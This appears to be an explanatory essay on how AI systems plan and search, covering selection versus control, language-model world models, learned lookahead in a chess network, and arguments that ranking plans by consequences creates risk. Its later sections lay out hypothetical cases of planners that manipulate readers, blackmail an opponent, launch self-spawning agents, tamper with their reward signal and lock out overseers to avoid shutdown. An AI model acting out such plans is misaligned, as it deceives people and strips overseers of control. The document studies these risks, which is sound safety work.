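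Karnofsky's argument holds for Google Maps, which draws the winning route by a fixed method. It is weaker for a language model that explains its own recommendation, because developers commonly train such models on people's approval. The model then has no fixed procedure for producing the explanation, though it may not be searching over the reader's reactions either. The shopping advisers show that training on approval can be enough to produce false reports. But Karnofsky was right that planning an action and selecting a report are separate steps, and a designer can score them differently. A separate risk is that the planning step ranks a harmful plan highest, which an honest report does not prevent.

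### Selection and control

Search is only one way to steer toward an outcome. *Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) distinguishes two processes that people call optimisation. In selection, a process can try any option, get feedback on it and try another, and only the final choice matters. Best-of-n sampling works this way. In control, a system acts in the world along a single path, and each action affects which options remain. A heat-seeking missile, for example, cannot return to the launch pad to try another route.

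A thermostat controls temperature without search. It keeps a room near a target temperature by turning on the heating when the room is too cold, without comparing or scoring candidates. A missile may even use a simple world model to track its target but decide how to turn with a formula instead of a search.

A chess program acts as a controller in the game, because it plays each move once and cannot take it back. It chooses that move as a selector, examining many continuations and discarding them without affecting its position. Demski notes that putting a search inside a controller is the best known way to build a very powerful controller.

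A planner can be judged as a selector, by how highly its plans score in its world model, or as a controller, by whether those plans succeed in the real environment. In the Wall task, a longer search made the planner a better selector but a worse controller.

Demski offers the distinction between selection and control as a rough grouping and discusses cases that blur it. One is the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. Every machine remains available, as in selection, but each pull costs or earns real money, so Demski classes it as control. Choosing which of five ad texts to show the next viewer is a similar problem. Ngo applies the distinction to people. In Ngo's example, a student who wants to run a large company first has to select a plan for getting there, whereas a chief executive mostly keeps a company on course.

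Whether a system selects or controls is a separate question from which of the two scoring formulas it uses. Proof search, for example, selects without regard to consequences, while a thermostat controls without scoring anything. World-state planning controls by selecting according to predicted consequences. This matters for safety because a system can steer without searching at run time. Demski suggests that a controller without internal search could still be severely misaligned, though it would not explicitly plan a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to stop doing so.

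The same system can also look different over a longer period. Suppose the manufacturer's AI emails the supplier every day for a month, always sending the best-written of three drafts. Each reply changes what the next email has to deal with, but the writing score doesn't depend on where the exchange leads. If the manufacturer switches to a scorer trained on past deliveries, the system still compares three drafts each day without simulating anything, but over the month it steers the supplier.

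## Systems that mix the two kinds of search

The predicted states in a plan can be sentences instead of images or lists of numbers. A language model can then write the candidate action, describe the state that would follow and grade the result. When the whole search consists of text, it is harder to tell whether the system is ranking output sequences or predicted world states.

### World states written in words

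*Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) introduced RAP, an early system of this kind. RAP uses different prompts to make one language model act as both the agent, which suggests or rates the next action, and the world model, which describes the state that the action would produce. A tree search similar to MuZero's selects which branch to extend.

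Their clearest test was Blocksworld, a puzzle in which an agent moves blocks one at a time to build specified stacks. The state is a written description of where each block is. The rules supply the legal actions, and the language model predicts what each one would change. The search is guided by two rewards. The first is the log probability the language model gives the action. The second grows with the number of goal conditions the predicted state meets, and becomes very large when it meets them all.

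Suppose the goal is to have the red block on the yellow one and the orange block on the red one. Putting orange on red first meets one of the two conditions, but the red block can't move with the orange one on top of it. Putting red on yellow first also meets one condition, and the next move can meet the other. Hao and colleagues describe a similar case, in which the tree search began with the wrong block, returned to an earlier state and found a working plan.

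The table shows the share of puzzles solved, grouped by the minimum number of steps needed. All rows except the last use LLaMA-33B, an early open model from Meta.

| Method | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One written plan | 17% | 2% | 0% |
| Ten written plans, counting any success | 23% | 7% | 0% |
| RAP, 10 rounds of search | 100% | 86% | 26% |
| RAP, 20 rounds of search | 100% | 88% | 42% |
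| One written plan by GPT-4 | 50% | 63% | 40% |

Ten independent plans did little better than one, so extra attempts alone do not explain the gain. Some of the gain may come from the list of legal actions and the check against the goal, which the written plans lacked. This is world-state planning because the second reward depends on where the blocks are predicted to end up. The world contains at most five blocks.

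Hao and colleagues also applied the method to the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. Here, a state is the set of values worked out so far, an action is a sub-question, and the "world model" produces the next state by answering it. The reward is

$$r = r_1^{\alpha}\, r_2^{1-\alpha},$$

where $r_1$ is the language model's estimate of how useful the sub-question is, $r_2$ is the share of repeated answers that agree, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. Neither term depends on anything outside the calculation, so this is output-sequence search, even though the system still has a part named "world model". It was also less of an improvement. Ten rounds of search gave 48.6% accuracy, compared with 46.8% for a majority vote among ten chains of thought. Combining the answers from all ten rounds raised accuracy to 51.6%.

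*When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a survey, compares such systems by what each node of the tree holds. In RAP, a node holds an action and a state. In ReST-MCTS*, another tree-search method, a node holds the reasoning written so far, which a language model grades. A node's contents are a useful clue to the kind of search, but they can mislead. In RAP's mathematics version, for example, the "state" may be only a stage of a calculation.

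### Predicting a web page before clicking

Language models can also predict how an action will change a web page, which is useful because many actions on websites are hard to undo. *Web Agents with World Models* (2024) gives the example of an agent that keeps buying a non-refundable item. The paper's agent uses a world model that describes only the important changes an action would make to the page, such as an updated price.

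*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a similar planner called WebDreamer. A language model proposes several actions and drops the irrelevant ones. A world model describes how each remaining action would change the page, and a language model grades the predicted result as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0). WebDreamer averages several such grades for each action, carries out the action with the highest average, then repeats the process from the real page that results. In one example, an agent shopping for a disk can click "Office Products", click "Electronics" or type "Disk" into the search box. It clicks "Electronics", which has the highest score, 0.8.

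Gu and colleagues compared WebDreamer with an agent that chooses each action directly. On one benchmark, they also tested a tree search that visits the actual pages and backtracks by resetting the site.

| Benchmark | Direct choice | WebDreamer | Tree search on real pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena (test copies of sites) | 17.6% | 23.6% | 26.2% |
| Online-Mind2Web (live sites) | 26.0% | 37.0% | Not feasible |
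| Mind2Web-Live (live sites) | 20.2% | 25.0% | Not feasible |

On the shopping tasks in VisualWebArena, the direct agent took 88 seconds on average, WebDreamer took 179 and tree search took 786. The results in the table used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, as the world model. With an untrained 7-billion-parameter model instead, WebDreamer solved 17.2% of the VisualWebArena tasks, slightly fewer than the agent that did not plan. Training the small model on 3.1 million recorded interactions raised this to 21.9%.

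WebDreamer did best when it predicted one step ahead, and its advantage shrank when it predicted two or three. Gu and colleagues traced this to imagined follow-up actions that were not available on the predicted page. These actions made every option look as if it would succeed, so the scores no longer separated good options from bad ones.

Part of the benefit might come from comparing several actions, even without predictions. Gu and colleagues tested this by having the scorer rate the actions directly, and found only a small gain over the agent that did not plan. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) reports a larger gain from comparison alone. On WebArena-Lite, another set of web tasks, GPT-4o succeeded 13.9% of the time when it chose one action directly and 21.8% when it proposed five and ranked them. Showing it the predicted result of each action raised success to 28.5%.

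The world model in that experiment learned to describe what is distinctive about each outcome. During training, a judge was given the model's description and two real pages, one produced by the action the model was describing and one by a different action. The world model was rewarded if the judge picked the page that matched the description. In tests on new examples, the judge chose correctly 80.8% of the time. When the same base model learned from the same data to write out the whole next page, the judge was right only 47.8% of the time, no better than guessing. A long copy of a page can miss the one change that matters, just as the street video showed the wrong traffic light.

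Guan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Using World Model*, predict the next screen in Microsoft Office, first as a written description of the change and then as an image. They checked whether an agent would choose the same action after reading the description as after seeing the real screen. With GPT-4.1-mini as the agent, the choices matched 56% of the time, up from 50% before training. A planner using these descriptions would therefore often act differently from one that saw the real screen.

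These web and office planners all score candidates by predicted states, but those states are mostly pages and screens. *DynaWeb* (2026) prompts its world model to leave out parts of a long page that the agent is unlikely to use. An agent that predicts a confirmation page after clicking "Place order" can score the click without accounting for the buyer's bank balance. With a different prompt, the world model could also predict the effect on the balance, so the scope of a language-based world model depends partly on its prompt.

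### Giving an agent a simulator

In these web planners, a program makes the language model compare predictions. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) instead lets agents decide when to simulate. It tests nine models from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families on two grid puzzles, a navigation task and a robot manipulation task. The simulator is an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions are always right.

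Access to the simulator lowered the average success rate of six models, raised it slightly for two and left one unchanged. GPT-5 used the simulator in about a fifth of tasks, and its success rate rose from 47% to 48%. Llama-4-Maverick used it in almost every task, and its success rate fell from 35% to 27%. Requiring the agents to simulate before acting made the results even worse.

Qian and colleagues found that agents often got stuck in loops, replanned without making progress or misread the simulated result. Runs with more simulations tended to fail more often, although difficult tasks could cause both the extra simulations and the failures. In separate tests with questions about images, agents mostly used a video model to confirm a guess they had already made. Qian and colleagues suggest having agents propose several possibilities and simulate each one, as the successful web planners do.

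These models are no longer the strongest, and newer ones may use simulators better. But the experiment shows that a system can contain a perfect world model and still not plan with it, because planning also requires the predictions to affect which action the system takes.

### Search inside and outside one text

Board games allow a cleaner comparison, because a program can check every predicted position. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024), Schultz, Adamek and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a language model entirely on game data written as text. Given a chess position and a move, the model writes the next position, lists the legal moves and estimates the chance of winning after each. The accuracy of its updated positions rounded to 100% on chess puzzles and was 99.6% on randomly generated boards unlike those in real games.

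In the external version, a separate program runs a tree search and calls the language model for each new position. No chess engine supplies the rules during the search. Higher Elo ratings below mean stronger play.

| Simulations per move | Estimated chess rating |
|---|---|
| None | 2923 |
| 100 | 2988 |
| 500 | 3131 |
| 2,000 | 3209 |

Schultz and colleagues warn that the ratings for the searching versions are not accurate on the usual scale, because that scale is based on fast games that these versions would be too slow to play. Comparing ratings within the table is more reliable.

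In the internal version, the language model writes the whole search as one text. Schultz and colleagues converted search trees into text and trained the model to produce similar text. The model lists promising moves, writes the position after each, evaluates the replies, carries the best values back up the tree and names its final move. In one example, it first rated a move to d6 highest. After following three moves one step further, it switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move.

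The model played better when its written search was larger. The largest search tested looked two moves deep and considered four options at each point, which gives up to 4 + 16 = 20 later positions. The model's written search followed the requested tree shape in 99.6% of 5,980 test positions.

The external and internal versions both do world-state planning, because they rank moves by the predicted chance of winning. The external version calls the language model hundreds of times, while the internal version calls it once. Someone who saw only the prompt and the single text it produced might call the internal version a policy, or think it was searching for a well-written answer. Its search is easy to recognise because the trees have a distinct format, which an ordinary chain of thought lacks. Schultz and colleagues leave open how to design a good value function for general conversation.

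### Direct and amortised optimisation

The AI researcher Beren Millidge separates two ways of finding a good output in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*. Direct optimisation works out the answer to each new problem when it arises. In a situation $x$, it looks for

$$a^*(x) = \arg\max_a U(x, a),$$

where $U$ is the value of action $a$. Tree search is the standard example. Amortised optimisation does most of the work in advance, by learning from past situations $x_i$ and good solutions $y_i$:

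$$\phi^* = \arg\min_\phi \sum_i L\big(f_\phi(x_i), y_i\big).$$

Here, $f_\phi$ is a network with parameters $\phi$, and $L$ measures its error. Given a new situation $x$, the network returns $f_{\phi^*}(x)$ in one pass. Training takes a lot of computation, but it is spread over many uses that each take little. In Millidge's example, a tree search could play chess arbitrarily well with only the rules and enough computation, while an amortised player would need to train on millions of games.

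With unlimited computation, a direct optimiser finds the best solution according to $U$, even if that solution differs greatly from its past behaviour, while an amortised optimiser becomes a better model of its training data. Millidge therefore expects amortised systems to stay closer to their previous behaviour and probably to be safer. The safety of a powerful direct optimiser depends on its reward function, while the safety of an amortised system also depends on the choice of training data. Millidge does not test these predictions. He expects advanced AI to combine the two methods, as AlphaGo did.

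This distinction does not line up with the one between scoring texts and scoring consequences. All four combinations exist.

| | Score depends on the text | Score depends on consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Best-of-n with a proof checker | MuZero choosing a move |
| Amortised | A model trained to write proofs that pass the checker | The Facebook ad writer trained on predicted clicks |

In the bottom row, as with Dreamer, the score shaped the network during training and need not be present at run time.

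An amortised network might also contain a direct optimiser, because for some problems the best way to get the right answer is to solve them on the spot. Millidge thought this would be hard within one pass through a network, which has a fixed number of layers and no loops. It could be easier over many passes, because a language model can write down an intermediate result and read it back later, as with the written chess trees. Finding search within a single pass requires looking at the network's internal activity.

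### Lookahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero, a leading neural-network chess program, normally combines a policy network with tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the policy network alone, which chooses a move in one pass through 15 layers. The paper uses about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves but a weaker version does not. The network receives only the starting position of each puzzle. In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4.

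Each layer of the network holds separate internal values for each square of the board. Jenner and colleagues made a small change to the board, such as adding or removing a piece, and ran the network again. They then copied the values for one square from the second run into the first and measured how much less likely the network became to choose the right move. If the network's choice depended on the rook's later move to h4, replacing the values for h4 should make the network less likely to choose the right move.

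In layer 10, disturbing the destination square of the player's next move after the current one lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The most important other square in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55, excluding the current move's destination and the square the researchers had altered.

Jenner and colleagues also found a connection that often carries information from the later move's destination to the current move's destination. They set the strength of this connection, one of about 1.5 million similar values, to zero. In more than 10% of the puzzles, this lowered the log odds by over 1.5, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 18%. A simple classifier reading the network's internal values predicted the player's later move with 92% accuracy in puzzles where the network had found a single best line. The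 two interventions show that the network uses this information, which the classifier's accuracy alone would not establish.

These puzzles are not typical chess positions. Jenner and colleagues chose ones that are hard to solve by simple rules of thumb, many involving sacrifices, and do not conclude that the network looks ahead in every position. Looking ahead along one line is also not a search, because a search has to compare several candidates. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, gives evidence that the network considers more than one line and processes information up to seven moves ahead, depending on the position.

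Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that the same network can look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move. They worked out which move the network would choose if its later layers contributed nothing. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer favoured the right move, but the final output did not. Jenner and colleagues' tests gave similar results on these puzzles, though the interventions had somewhat smaller effects, so the lookahead was still working.

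The right move usually involved a sacrifice, and in 68% of cases the network replaced it with a quiet move. Yet in 97% of the puzzles, the network's own estimate of its winning chances was higher after the right move. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers had learned a general preference for safe play. When they adjusted the network's internal values to counter that preference, it chose the right move in 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong.

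The network's training helps explain the mixture. Its policy learned to match how often a tree search visited each move, so an amortised optimiser learned from examples that a direct optimiser produced. The trained network does some lookahead, but its learned heuristics can override it.

Sandmann and colleagues also cite Bush and colleagues (2025) as evidence of planning in a network that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The technique that revealed the overridden solutions is harder to use on language models because it reads their prediction from only one position in the text, whereas the chess network has separate values for every square and uses all of them to choose a move.

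### When an agent must contain a world model

Another approach is to use an agent's choices to infer what it has learned. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent competent at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned how its environment works. The proof applies whatever the agent's architecture or training.

It assumes a fully observable environment with a finite number of states. The agent has at least two actions and can reach every state from every other. The probability $p$ that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state does not change over time. A goal $\psi$ is a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For example, a robot might have to either fix a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm.

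The agent has a policy $\pi$ that chooses an action based on the goal and on what has happened so far. It need not be perfect, but for every such goal it must satisfy

$$P(\psi \text{ achieved} \mid \pi) \ge (1-\delta)\max_{\pi'} P(\psi \text{ achieved} \mid \pi').$$

With $\delta = 0.1$, for example, its chance of success must be at least 90% of the best possible chance. The theorem says that for $n > 1$, the policy alone is enough to work out an estimate $\hat{p}$ of each such probability, with error

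$$|\hat{p} - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

If the true probability is 0.8 and $\delta = 0.1$, the estimate is within 0.084 for $n = 51$ and within 0.027 for $n = 501$. An agent that can handle longer goals must therefore contain a more accurate model. It may be hard to infer the probability of a rare event from the policy, though. If the true probability is 0.001, the bound for $n = 51$ is about 0.007, seven times the probability itself.

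In the proof, a tester infers probabilities from an agent's choices between two incompatible goals. Suppose a lever opens a gate 80% of the time. The tester lets the agent aim for the gate to open either more than $k$ times or at most $k$ times in the next ten pulls, and the agent's first action shows which goal it has chosen. An ideal agent chooses "more than" for $k = 7$, which has a 68% chance of success, and "at most" for $k = 8$, which has a 62% chance. The switch shows that the probability is roughly 0.8. With more pulls, the estimate becomes more precise.

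A short-sighted agent's policy reveals much less. If the next action must always achieve the goal, the agent needs to know only which action is most likely to work. For example, it should choose the left lever over the right one whether their chances of success are 90% and 80% or 20% and 10%. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect policy for such immediate goals need not reveal anything about the size of a transition probability. Such an agent may still have a world model but doesn't need one.

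Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The average error of the recovered model still shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ was the length of the longest goal the agent could handle well on average. This suggests the result is fairly robust, at least in a small environment that the agent can observe fully. They leave open what an agent would have to learn when parts of the world are hidden.

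As Richens and colleagues make clear, the theorem does not show that the agent searches over its world model, or uses it to plan at all. An engineer could work out the best action for every situation and goal and store the answers in a table. The table would satisfy the theorem's assumption, so a tester could recover the transition probabilities by looking up enough entries. But the engineer would have done all the planning before the agent was switched on, and the agent would just look up one action each time.

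### Why an architecture diagram is not enough

An architecture diagram shows a system's parts and how information can flow between them, which is not enough to determine which kind of search the system performs or whether it searches at all. RAP has the same parts when it arranges blocks and when it does arithmetic, and an agent can have a simulator that it never runs. As *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* points out, the same kind of predictive model can be used to plan, to train a policy or as part of generating an action.

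To find out whether a prediction affects the choice, someone has to change the prediction and see whether the choice changes, much as in the mail-server test. Suppose a reasoning model writes the email to the late supplier. Its diagram shows a request going in and an email coming out. In its chain of thought, the model predicts that the supplier will ignore a polite message, then writes a firm one. An engineer could replace that prediction with "this supplier responds fastest to polite messages" and let the model continue.

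If the model now usually writes a polite email, the prediction affects its choice. To tell whether the model is searching, the engineer would also have to check whether it compares several possible emails. If the email stays firm, the written prediction probably had little influence. The model might still have predicted the supplier's reaction without writing it down. To find out, the engineer would need experiments on the model's internal values like those on the chess network.

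## The argument that risk comes from ranking by consequences

Checking whether a system ranks its options by predicted effects is worthwhile only if such ranking is more dangerous than ranking by style or correctness. The argument that it is more dangerous has three premises.

1. When a search ranks candidates by their effects on the world, candidates that pursue instrumental subgoals tend to win, because money, access and time help with almost any aim.
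2. When the score ignores effects, pursuing such a subgoal gives a candidate no advantage.
3. More search strengthens whatever advantage the score gives.

If all three hold, what a search scores determines the kind of risk, and the amount of search determines its size.

A small calculation shows why plans with instrumental subgoals might so often rank highest. Suppose a planner can send a van to a crossroads, from which it can reach any of three towns, or down a lane that leads to a fourth. The planner values one town most, but we don't know which. If each town is equally likely to be the one it values most, that town lies beyond the crossroads three times out of four. Money and computing power are like the crossroads because they keep many outcomes within reach. However, this assumes that every goal is equally likely, and designers don't pick goals at random.

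Now suppose the manager with the late supplier asks for a plan instead of an email. In 2% of the plans the policy drafts, the system first obtains a password to the supplier's ordering system. The password makes it easier to move the order up the queue, so a scorer that predicts delivery always ranks these plans above the others. If the policy drafts $n$ plans, this scorer selects a password plan with probability $1 - 0.98^n$. A scorer that grades only grammar doesn't favor password plans, because they are as grammatical as the others.

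| Plans drafted (n) | Password plan wins under the delivery score | Password plan wins under the grammar score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 2% |
| 100 | 87% | 2% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 2% |

The last column stays at 2% only because grammar and the password are unrelated. If the policy's more thorough plans were both better written and more likely to include the password, a search for good grammar would also favour plans that include the password, and more drafts would strengthen this effect. Scoring plans without regard to their effects therefore removes one reason a harmful plan might be selected, but the selected plan could still be harmful.

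The premise about more search also needs qualifying, because search strengthens an advantage in the score, and that advantage is real only if the scorer's predictions are accurate. In the Wall task, searching longer improved the predicted result but worsened the real one.

### Plans that are "likely to work"

The premise about scores that ignore effects is the most disputed, because a search over texts can rank by consequences without anyone intending it. Raemon's *What’s Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* fictionalises a conversation with John Wentworth, an alignment researcher. They consider asking an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, for a plan to cure cancer.

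Wentworth's character imagines a list of all possible plans, ranked by how likely they are to work. Most of the workable plans involve acquiring resources, because resources help with hard tasks. Most of those plans acquire resources in ways that conflict with human values, because human values are complicated and few possible plans respect them all. The list contains no agent that chooses or acts, but a person who carried out the top plan by hand would bring about the same outcome.

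Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, and Yudkowsky argued about this in written conversations in September 2021. Ngo suggested a system that writes plans for people to read and never carries them out. Yudkowsky asked how it would select the plans. He argued that a plan is a path through time to an outcome, so selecting plans for their outcomes is consequentialist whatever does the selecting. He attributed the danger to "the work you're trying to do" rather than to the planner. He gave the example of a malfunctioning time machine that emits whatever output will in fact lead to more paperclips. The machine has no mind, but if killing its builders would lead to more paperclips, it may emit an output that kills them.

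The score in the cancer example is

$$S(c) = P(\text{cure} \mid \text{somebody carries out } c).$$

This score ranks candidates by their consequences, even though every candidate is a text. The argument from dangerous plans shows that few searches for useful advice ignore effects, because a user who asks for something that works is already asking for a search that considers them. It doesn't refute the premise that a score that ignores effects gives resource-gathering no advantage.

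Ngo then asked whether training could produce a planner that spends 99% of its time on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that a system designing nanotechnology would be lethal if it spent 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators.

The form of the score affects how much manipulation helps. Suppose a plan has an 80% chance of working if somebody follows it. A frank description would alarm readers, and only 30% would follow the plan. With a misleading description, 95% would. If the score assumes that somebody follows the plan, both descriptions get 80%. If it predicts what will happen when the system shows the plan to a reader, the frank version gets $0.30 \times 0.80 = 24\%$ and the misleading one gets 76%. A designer can remove the advantage of deceiving the reader by using the first kind of score, but a harmful plan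 may still rank first.

Ngo also proposed a planner that solves only hypothetical problems. Yudkowsky accepted that it might be somewhat safer, but called it "only one line of outer shell command away" from the dangerous kind, because anyone could give it a description of the real world as its next hypothetical. Tallinn had said much the same about Karnofsky's tool ten years earlier.

### What the scorer can recognise

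One reply to the argument from dangerous plans is that a scorer can select only for effects it can recognise. Suppose one of the cancer plans includes secretly taking control of a chain of hospitals, so that trials can start without the usual approvals. Three scorers could all claim to measure how likely the plan is to work:

- A network trained on laboratory results predicts whether the proposed drug kills tumour cells. The hospitals make no difference to its score.
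- A network trained on experts' ratings predicts whether experts will find the proposal convincing. The hospitals probably lower its score.
- A planner with a detailed world model predicts each step from the laboratory to the patient. The hospitals raise its score.

Only the last of these rewards the power grab. With the others, a very long search is more likely to over-optimise, finding a drug that scores well because of the network's mistakes (with the laboratory scorer) or a proposal that merely impresses experts (with the ratings scorer).

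This protection weakens as scorers improve. A large language model that grades plans has been trained on many texts about how money and influence help people succeed, so it can favour plans that gain them without simulating anything. The same knowledge should help it recognise harm, and a designer can instruct it to subtract points for harmful plans. Raemon worries that training an oracle to produce only reasonable-seeming plans may leave the plans whose harm is better hidden. The supplier example had the same problem when the manager penalised only lies that the supplier would discover.

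Wentworth's list also includes every possible plan, while a real search compares only the plans it generates. A policy trained on human writing mostly generates the kinds of plans that people write. A plan chosen from a hundred of its drafts will be similar to those, but a search that refines its candidates over many rounds can produce very different plans.

In the comments on Raemon's post, Ngo replaced "cure cancer" with other tasks, including beating a chess grandmaster, solving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company and taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same structure for each task, but it clearly fails for chess. Something other than that structure must therefore explain when a task becomes dangerous. Ngo guessed that the argument also fails for the Riemann hypothesis.

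Another commenter suggested that a task is safer if it is easy and isolated from the real world. Yudkowsky had made a similar distinction in the conversation with Ngo. He thought it was plausibly much easier to build a non-agentic superhuman theorem prover than a non-agentic scientist, because a scientist has to model the real world and choose experiments based on what they will reveal.

Plans for such work are also hard to write in advance. If a project has ten experiments with ten possible results each, a complete plan needs ten billion branches. A commenter on Raemon's post therefore expected a useful oracle either to recommend running another AI that responds to results as they arrive, or to ask for each result and then give the next action. The first option requires somebody to make the other AI safe, and the second is effectively model-predictive control with people carrying out the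 actions. The commenter acknowledged that curing cancer might need neither, since very fast trial and error might be enough.

### A text model that recommends an agent

In Veedrac's *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, a dangerous plan comes from a system that does no planning search. The essay imagines a very capable language model with no goals of its own and no memory between queries. A user asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests two online shops. When the user asks for a better way, the model replies with a short program that queries the model for a list of ideas, queries it again for code to implement each idea, and runs the code.

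In one ending, the user reads the program and decides not to run it. In the other, the program starts more programs, some of which help the others coordinate, until together they form an agent that pursues paperclips without limit. Veedrac concludes that the danger comes from being extremely good at general tasks, because that makes it possible to find dangerous solutions. Agents are an effective tool for many tasks, so a model trained to give good answers may recommend one.

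Veedrac's essay is more of a problem for the view that danger comes only from run-time search than for the view that the type of score matters, because training can also select for consequences. Veedrac grants that the model's answer reflects what the program would achieve. A helpful answer to a question about getting paperclips is one that works, so training a model to be helpful can teach it to favour effective plans, much as training on predicted clicks taught Meta's model to write effective ads.

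A commenter on *Optimality is the tiger* objected that Veedrac had presented an intuition as an argument, and said the idea that agency is independent of optimisation power is clearly false. The story does assume its most important step, from a fragile script to a coordinated swarm, and Veedrac admits that the script might crash. But its more modest point, that a system that does no search at run time can still recommend a search which the user may then run, doesn't depend on the swarm.

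### Why the chess planner threatens nobody

AlphaZero is no danger to anyone, even though it ranks moves by their consequences and looks many moves ahead. Its search does favour instrumental subgoals, such as capturing a rook or controlling the centre of the board, because they help with many different ways of winning. But these resources are all on the board, because the states AlphaZero predicts contain nothing outside the game, such as money, a power cable or the opponent's private life.

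A commenter on Raemon's post describes what might happen if a system with the same goal had a larger world model. The system searches for the plan most likely to beat a grandmaster and finds one that begins with a question about the grandmaster's recent trip to Madrid. The grandmaster realises that the system knows about an affair and decides to lose.

So the argument needs a third factor, the scope of the world model, besides the type of score and the amount of search. *Agents are dangerous*, a page from a wiki on the theory of agents, says in general terms that a general-purpose search can optimise over any domain its world model covers.

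Three parts of the world matter most. If the model represents people, the search can find plans that work by persuading or deceiving them. If it represents the scorer, the search can find plans that change the score directly. If it represents the AI itself, the search can compare futures in which the AI keeps running with futures in which somebody switches it off. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that traditional theories of rational action treat the agent as separate from its environment, so it never has to reason about itself. A real machine is part of its environment, and somebody can modify it.

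Leaving something out of the model stops the search from planning around it, but does not always prevent harm. For example, the warehouse cart breaks a vase that its model does not represent. In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher, considers an agent whose predictions all assume that nobody will press its off switch. The agent would not try to protect the switch, but it might launch a helper program for some other reason, and the helper would keep running after somebody switched off the original.

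A narrow scope is also hard to keep. A value-equivalent model has to account for anything that changes later reward, so if people sometimes switch a robot off, training pushes its model to predict when they will. Cohen expects most advanced agents to model the real world, because most economically useful work happens there and developers will probably start from pre-trained world models. One exception is AlphaTensor, a DeepMind system that found ways to multiply matrices by searching a small mathematical space, but people had to recognise that the answers would be useful outside that space. Cohen argues that a very advanced agent could choose such problems itself, which would leave developers with less reason to confine it to a single problem.

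A planner's horizon matters because gathering resources takes time to become useful. A planner that counts only consequences within the next hour may still choose a lie that works within that hour, but it gains nothing from spending a month acquiring money. A long horizon is harmless if the scope is narrow enough. For example, AlphaZero's value estimate covers the whole rest of the game, but nothing outside it.

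### A planner that models its own reward

Scope and horizon both matter in reward tampering, where an AI interferes with the process that supplies its reward. In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen imagines a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. The number is always right. A camera reads it and passes it to an AI as a reward, and the AI learns which actions raise the reward.

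As long as nobody interferes, the rewards look the same whether they come from the number on the box or from whatever number the camera records. Holding a card with "1" written on it in front of the camera would show which explanation is right.

Suppose the box shows 0.7 on days when the system does useful work and 0.5 on days when it doesn't. The planner looks 100 days ahead and compares three plans. It can do useful work, put the card in front of the camera, or spend five days locking people out of the room and then put up the card. If people can get in, they will find the card after ten days and switch the system off, which ends the reward. The table gives the total reward that three world models predict for each plan.

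| Plan | Model of the box only | Model of the box and camera | Model of the box, camera and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do useful work | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Put up the card | 50 | 100 | 10 |
| Lock people out, then put up the card | 50 | 97.5 | 97.5 |

With the narrowest model, the planner does useful work. When the model includes the camera, the planner puts up the card, and people find it. When the model also includes people, the planner locks them out before putting up the card. In every case, the planner compares the same three plans and scores them by predicted reward. The widest model is also the most accurate, so the planner becomes more dangerous as its predictions improve.

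Shortening the horizon only partly helps. Over ten days, the widest model predicts rewards of 7, 10 and 7.5, so the planner puts up the card but leaves people alone. Locking them out scores highest only when the horizon is longer than 12.5 days.

*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) describes this as an incentive for the agent to gain arbitrary power and use it to intervene in its own reward. The paper proposes a safeguard that combines a short horizon with physical confinement. The agent counts only the reward within one episode and stays sealed in a box with its human operator until the episode ends.

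Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, give the general argument. People send a reward to tell an agent that something in the world is satisfactory, but the agent may conclude that the reward signal itself was what satisfied them. No observation can refute this. The argument has six assumptions, which Cohen later defended one by one:

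1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about an unknown environment at least as well as a person does.
2. It probably understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on them.
3. It probably has no large built-in bias against the hypothesis that the goal concerns the physical reward signal.
4. An experiment to test that hypothesis is possible and costs little.
5. If nobody can find a theoretical reason why something is impossible, an agent with enough possible actions can probably do it.
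6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one in any game that it is possible to win. The relevant game here is a contest with people over resources and infrastructure.

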